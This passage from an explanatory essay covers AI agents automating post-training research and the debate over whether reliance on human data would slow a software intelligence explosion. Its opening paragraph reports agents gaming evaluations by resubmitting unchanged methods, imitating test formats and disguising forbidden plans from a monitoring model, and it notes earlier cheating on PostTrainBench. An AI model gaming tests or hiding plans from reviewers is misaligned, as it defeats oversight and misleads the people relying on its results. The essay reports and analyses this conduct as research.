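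The main study had much less cheating than PostTrainBench. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated the format of a test or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. Like the agents, the monitor was Opus 4.8, so it could have missed tricks that the agents didn't regard as cheating.

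All of this depends on having a test, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could then produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner agree that their results may not extend to such tasks, and they chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks already existed.

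### Tasks and tools for better agents

Developers can also train models to do this kind of work, which requires many practice tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) introduces a system that supplies post-training tasks on a large scale. Each task is executable, so developers can record an agent's attempts and use the recordings to post-train a model.

Other systems leave the agent's underlying model unchanged and organise its work. DataMaster keeps a tree of the datasets an agent has tried and a shared pool of the sources it has found. ANDES has the agent write the training data itself, then uses reports on the trained model's weaknesses to decide what to write next. Both have raised scores on PostTrainBench, but the gains may partly reflect better adaptation to its seven tests. The next step is to check whether the same systems help on tests their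 designers never used.

Models also help build ordinary training environments, for example by doing the installation step for the SWE-rebench coding tasks. Model-written tests need an outside check, as DeepSeek's did, so generating thousands of environments is easier than making sure they are worth training on.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Small public experiments can't show how much of this work agents do inside AI companies. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* makes the same point about public benchmarks, then uses the company's own records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of the code Claude writes has become the bottleneck.

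In September, Anthropic reported in a broader index that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction.

The first of these claims measures a share of code, the second a share of work that Claude is judged to lead, and the third a level of ability. A company could reach 80% on the first measure while people made every important decision about the data. All three claims are self-reported, and none gives a figure for data curation, grader design or evaluation. A single total wouldn't show whether agents did equal shares of the filtering and the grader design, or most of the filtering and very little of the grader design.

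Staff estimates wouldn't settle the matter either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside evaluator's assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites earlier research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. A log of who chose each dataset, wrote each grader and approved each result would be more useful evidence.

### The human inputs that remained

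- **PostTrainBench:** Researchers set the goal by choosing the model and the test. People had written many of the test questions, answers and health rubrics, as well as some of the public data that agents trained on. Programs and judge models did the scoring, under rules that the researchers had written and had to tighten after early cheating.
- **Automated researchers:** People chose the ten failures, selected and validated the tests, and decided how much loss of general ability to allow. The agents drew on published methods instead of expert answers written for the task. Models approved the code and checked for cheating, while the short papers let people inspect the methods afterwards.
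- **Coding environments built with a model's help:** For SWE-rebench, people supplied the goal, the test and the expert answer through ordinary software work, and a program made the final check.
- **Work inside the laboratories:** People still choose research priorities at OpenAI and review code at Anthropic. The published totals leave open who writes the tests and the expert answers.

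## Whether the need for human data would slow automated self-improvement

If agents took over the work that still needs people, each model could help build a better one without waiting for people. Researchers call the most dramatic version a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, become better at improving it as a result, and accelerate progress even with the same supply of chips. "Software" here includes training data as well as network designs and training methods, so the outcome depends partly on how much of the data still has to come from people.

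### When research feeds on itself

In the usual model, research effort improves software, and better software increases research effort, because a company can run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. But improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which effect is stronger.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, express the balance as the returns to software research, $r$, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware.

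Suppose researchers have put in 100 units of work so far. If $r$ is 1, the next doubling of software takes another 100 units and the one after it takes 200. After the first doubling, the AI researchers do twice as much work a month, so both doublings take the same time. If $r$ is 2, they take 41 and 59 units, and the second takes 0.7 times as long as the first. If $r$ is 0.5, they take 300 and 1,200 units, and the second takes twice as long. Progress therefore accelerates only when $r$ is above 1.

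Davidson and Houlden's full formula for the time $T$ that software takes to double is

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

The number $p$ is below 1 when extra researchers add less than their share, because they duplicate each other's work or compete for a fixed amount of compute. The example above sets $p$ to 1. Davidson and Houlden set it to 0.3 in their middle assumptions, which makes the changes in speed much gentler.

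They estimate that $r$ is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At the median, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. At the top of the range, each takes 14% less time, and at the bottom, 37% more. They also assume that $r$ falls as software approaches its limits, so at the median, progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

They reached 1.2 through a series of adjustments.

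| Adjustment | Median estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Starting point: past progress in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as easy improvements run out | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and changing a single guess can move the result across the threshold. For example, leaving out the increase for post-training lowers the last figure to about 0.8.

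### Data gains inside past software progress

Estimates of $r$ usually compare growth in software with growth in the number of researchers. For language models, part of the growth in software came from better data, and some of that data came from people outside the research teams, such as doctors who wrote rubrics. If an estimate leaves those people out, it counts their contribution as the researchers' and would be too high for a forecast in which AI systems replace the researchers but can't replace the outside experts.

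The error needn't be large to matter. If a language-model estimate of $r$ were 1.2, and more than a sixth of past progress had depended on human data work that AI systems couldn't do, the remaining $r$ would be below 1. Patel and Han found yearly gains of 1.51x for data and 1.24x for recipes, so data accounted for about two thirds of the growth. Most of those data gains came from better selection of web pages, which models and programs already do, so removing all of them, which would leave an $r$ of about 0.4, would be much too large a correction.

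Ho discusses two further corrections in a newsletter for Epoch AI. Some estimates of $r$ assume that software progress runs at 3x a year. Ho's best guess of 10x would raise them, several-fold by his account, although 10x a year is only 2.1 times as many doublings as 3x. The second correction would lower the estimates, because gains that appear only as training runs grow would stop if compute stayed fixed.

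Data could weaken that second correction, because better data may improve models without larger training runs. Ho accepts that building better training environments might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. He still thinks one is unlikely because he expects compute limits to be strong. He gives about a 15% chance to software improving 100,000-fold in a year.

### Two delays that Forethought expects

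In its essay of 8 September 2026, Forethought accepts that much past progress may have come from data. It expects two delays after a company reaches the point where it could make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers.

The first comes from what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the level of the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things people have built. A developer can raise its data to that level by hiring people who already have the skill, but there is nobody it can hire to raise it further. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples.

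AI systems would then have to make the better data themselves. One method is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train the next model to give the same answer quickly. This uses a lot of compute, but it can work wherever checking an answer is easier than finding it. Experts already write some tasks that they can check but couldn't solve themselves, so some training already goes beyond what experts can do. Forethought also concedes that data in many fields is already close to the best that human experts can produce. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the need for human data would probably delay self-improvement only slightly.

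The second delay, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax, comes from new techniques. Today's models can use the Transformer well because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. When an AI system invents a replacement, the only text about it at first is the system's own write-up. A person might learn the technique from that, but current models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. AI systems might therefore match people at using techniques that people invented, but do worse than people at using new ones that AI systems invent.

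Developers could teach models a new technique by having models write a large, varied set of examples of it in use. They could also improve sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each example. Once models learn about as efficiently as people, a short write-up of the technique would be enough.

Forethought doesn't expect a shortage in the quantity of data to matter at this stage. Software progress lowers the need for data as well as compute, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment.

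Forethought's central claim is that the delays slow every step by about the same proportion, so they don't stop progress from accelerating. In an example from the essay's notes, Forethought supposes that going from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would take four months, and reaching superintelligence would take one more. The delays might stretch these steps to six months and six weeks, but the second would still be much faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole process, though this is a judgement and doesn't come from a model.

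The notes also describe a case in which the ceiling makes later acceleration stronger. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, this has slowed past progress further each year. Beyond the ceiling, these additional slowdowns would stop, and $r$ would be higher than past trends suggest. Forethought thinks this is less likely than a single jump in difficulty, because extracting data from people and making it from scratch are quite different activities.

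### A constant handicap and a growing one

Some simple numbers show how much depends on the handicap staying the same. Suppose the first step takes 6 months without any data problem, and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The steps then add up to

$$6 + 4.2 + 2.94 + \dots = \frac{6}{1-0.7} = 20 \text{ months}$$

At Davidson and Houlden's median, with $r$ held at 1.2, a step of this kind would improve software roughly a thousandfold. The table adds a 50% handicap to the first step and varies what happens afterwards.

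| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 20 months |
| 50% throughout | 9.0 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 30 months |
| Starts at 50%, step times grow by a further 20% each time | 9.0 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 56 months |
| Starts at 50%, step times grow by a further 50% each time | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 10.4 | No limit |

A constant handicap lengthens the whole process, but each step still takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the handicap grows by 50% with each step, that ratio becomes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so progress slows down. Growth of 43% per step is enough to cancel the acceleration. Even growth of 11% per step would double the total to 40 months, so Forethought's estimate of the delay would be too low.

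Forethought expects a constant handicap because no step above the ceiling can draw on better human data, so the lack affects every step equally. This is plausible where a program can score the result, such as how fast some code runs, because the score is as accurate for a superhuman answer as for a poor one. It's less convincing where people or models have to judge. People can probably check most of the work of a system slightly better than they are, but much less of the work of one far beyond them. As a small example of this, R-Zero's majority-vote labels became less accurate as its problems got harder.

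The paradigm tax could also fall from one technique to the next if each step improved sample efficiency. Nobody has measured whether it would rise or fall.

### What happens if people stay in the loop

Forethought's comparison assumes that AI systems no longer wait for people. If they still do, the handicap grows automatically.

Suppose a development cycle takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 writing tasks, answers and rubrics. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the remaining 80 days shrink to 8 and the cycle takes 28 days:

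$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

The whole cycle runs only about 3.6 times faster, and human data work now takes up 71% of it. Doubling the AI's speed again shortens the cycle to 24 days. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below 20 days, a fivefold speed-up.

With the 20 days of human work, development takes 2.8 times as long as a fully automated cycle when AI is ten times faster than people, 4.8 times as long when it is 20 times faster, and almost 21 times as long when it is 100 times faster. As in the previous table, the slowdown grows as AI gets faster, even though the human work is no harder than before.

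The example assumes that people and AI take turns. If they worked at the same time, the cycle could take 20 days at ten times the speed. Developers could also hire more experts, prepare tasks in advance or use each task in several cycles. These measures help less when a new technique creates a need for data that nobody predicted. Forethought expects people to keep contributing until fairly deep into an intelligence explosion, so the early part of one might look more like this example than like Forethought's own.

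### Data that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy group GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research wouldn't quickly produce systems that excel at everything else. He says that models get good at the tasks they are trained on, and that for most jobs the training material doesn't exist.

Most text describes work without recording it. Reed gives the example of the card game Dominion. Strategy advice is plentiful online, and Claude can write more of it, but Claude doesn't play especially well, because learning to predict advice isn't the same as learning to win. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because public code is the work itself.

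He gives the same answer to the hope that models will become more sample-efficient. Even a model that learns a thousand times more from each example needs some examples to learn anything.

Reed doubts that AI systems could fill the gap by simulating jobs, because they would have trouble knowing whether a simulation was realistic without access to the real job. For example, he says software project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Other outcomes depend on what customers or voters will choose, and that information doesn't exist until they choose. An isolated system could therefore keep improving its test scores without improving at the work.

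Reed's essay is mainly about what happens after AI research is automated, but in Transformer's article on the dispute, he extends the argument to AI research itself. Designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and running huge computing clusters all involve skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings and their first attempt to use them would fail. Enough delays like this could add up to several years.

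Dwarkesh Patel, who ran the 2019–2025 comparison with Han, suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field and skill". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to self-driving cars, according to Transformer. Their developers relied on repeated practice, much as AlphaZero did, but the process has taken decades instead of hours because safety and practical constraints slow each round of learning.

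The car example is strong evidence about physical work, where mistakes can kill people. It is weaker evidence about AI research, most of which happens on computers that the developer owns. Patel's claim is also mostly about how widely AI can be useful, since a company doesn't need a model that practises law to improve its training methods.

Reed's claim about research skills is more relevant to self-improvement, but it seems too strong for the parts of research that give quick feedback. For example, each short training run by Anthropic's automated researchers produced a new record of what worked. But a frontier training run can take months, so there will never be many examples of how to plan one well. Tacit skill is therefore most likely to slow automation in the few large, expensive decisions that small experiments can't settle.

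### Sample efficiency and automatic tests

The main reply to these critics is that models won't always need so much data. In the Transformer article, Tom Davidson of Forethought cites people as evidence that learning from less is possible. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its cars.

Forethought adds that a learning method usually transfers to new subjects much better than a trained model does. For example, AlphaZero used the same method for every game, and the Transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. AI systems could therefore develop an efficient learning method on digital tasks, test it on very different tasks, and then use it to learn real jobs from about as much data as a person needs.

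Reed replies that nobody can tell which learning method is best without testing them on a varied set of real problems. He is probably right that some real problems are necessary, but choosing between methods may require far fewer problems than training on every job would. A developer could test methods on accounting software, video games and unfamiliar programming languages without recording accountants at work.

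A bigger difficulty is when sample efficiency would improve. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers while its sample efficiency is still poor, and to fix this during the explosion. A reader suggested in a comment on Forethought's essay that the explosion might not start until models learn about as efficiently as people, because good judgement about a fast-moving field depends on learning from few examples. Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved over time, so there is little basis for predicting how soon it will match people's.

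Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replies that developers can test improvements to data automatically. An automated researcher could run thousands of comparisons between small models, like those Li and colleagues used to choose a web filter, without asking anyone which data looks better.

This answers the claim that improving data must always involve human judgement. But it doesn't supply the tests, and a loop that chooses data by test score will improve only what the tests measure. Greenblatt's point is therefore strongest for gains with a reliable score, such as finding a bug or reaching a lower loss. For jobs where even the developer's tests are a poor guide, Reed's objection is at its strongest.

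For jobs outside AI companies, the remaining question is how long it would take to record people doing them. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion. Developers could get the recordings that quickly only if employers agreed to share them.

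Firms might have good reasons to refuse to sell their data. In Forethought's example, three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, they earn $9 between them, but if only two sell, the third becomes so valuable that it earns $4 alone. Each firm then has a reason to hold out, since an equal share of the $9 is only $3. Forethought thinks exclusive arrangements, in which the trained model works only for the firm that supplied the data, would solve most such problems. Firms that distrust the AI company could still decline.

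### A first estimate of the loop's strength

Few people have tried to measure whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough attempt in September 2026. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. Their condition is

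$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at about 1 because efficiency and effort have both been growing roughly 3x a year. The last term measures how much capability rises with software efficiency. They put it at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

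The middle term is how much one extra point on that index raises AI research productivity. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. The product is then about 0.6, so better models speed up research, but not enough to keep progress accelerating without more inputs.

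The result depends on how much of past progress came from data and how fast software has improved. If half of the growth in software efficiency depended on human data work that AI couldn't continue, the first term would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would double to about 31%. If software progress has instead been 10x a year, as Ho guesses, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%.

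Estimates of research effort are uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that increase would raise the estimated growth of research effort and lower the estimated return on it. The 9% figure also rests on self-reported productivity gains, which ranged from 1.4x to 2x in a METR survey of technical workers and reached about 4x in an Anthropic document. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so a loop that falls short now may not do so for long.

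Their paper lists data among several possible bottlenecks but doesn't estimate how strong a bottleneck it is, partly because developers' spending on data is hardly documented in public. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote in a July 2026 note for METR that the evidence for any kind of bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work, for which data is lacking. Both sides of the dispute could then be partly right: software efficiency could rise rapidly, as Forethought expects, while the lack of data Reed describes held back abilities such as running a company. According to the paper, such progress would be very uneven, with large gains in mathematics and coding. Success in the wider economy could later pay for more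 data and computing power, or produce data directly as people use the systems, but those effects take longer.

### Telling a data limit from a compute limit

A shortage of compute could stop an intelligence explosion even if data were unlimited. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, because testing new ideas takes large experiments and the supply of chips would barely grow in so short a time. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, if about two thirds of research output depends on compute and compute is fixed, only about a third of the returns remain, which is below the threshold of 1 needed for an explosion.

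Compute is also a limit because some gains depend on larger training runs. In its essay on data, Forethought says that fixed training compute might halve $r$ and could very plausibly block an intelligence explosion. Halving $r$ would lower Davidson and Houlden's median from 1.2 to 0.6, although their estimate already includes some adjustment for fixed hardware. The essay's title can therefore be read too broadly. Forethought argues that data alone won't prevent an intelligence explosion, and leaves open whether compute will.

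In practice, the limits on data and compute affect each other. When developers have to replace human data by having models reason for longer or generate millions of examples, they need more compute. With a fixed number of chips, they would have to take that compute from experiments. Better data can also save compute by letting a developer reach the same capability with a smaller training run.

Experiments could tell them apart. The same summary describes proposals to isolate the role of data in software gains and to give research teams randomly assigned compute budgets. A developer could also spend the same amount on extra compute for some automated research teams and on new expert data for others, then compare how much faster each group improved its models. If expert data helped much more, and its advantage grew as the AI researchers got better, that would be evidence for the growing handicap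 that Forethought's argument rules out.
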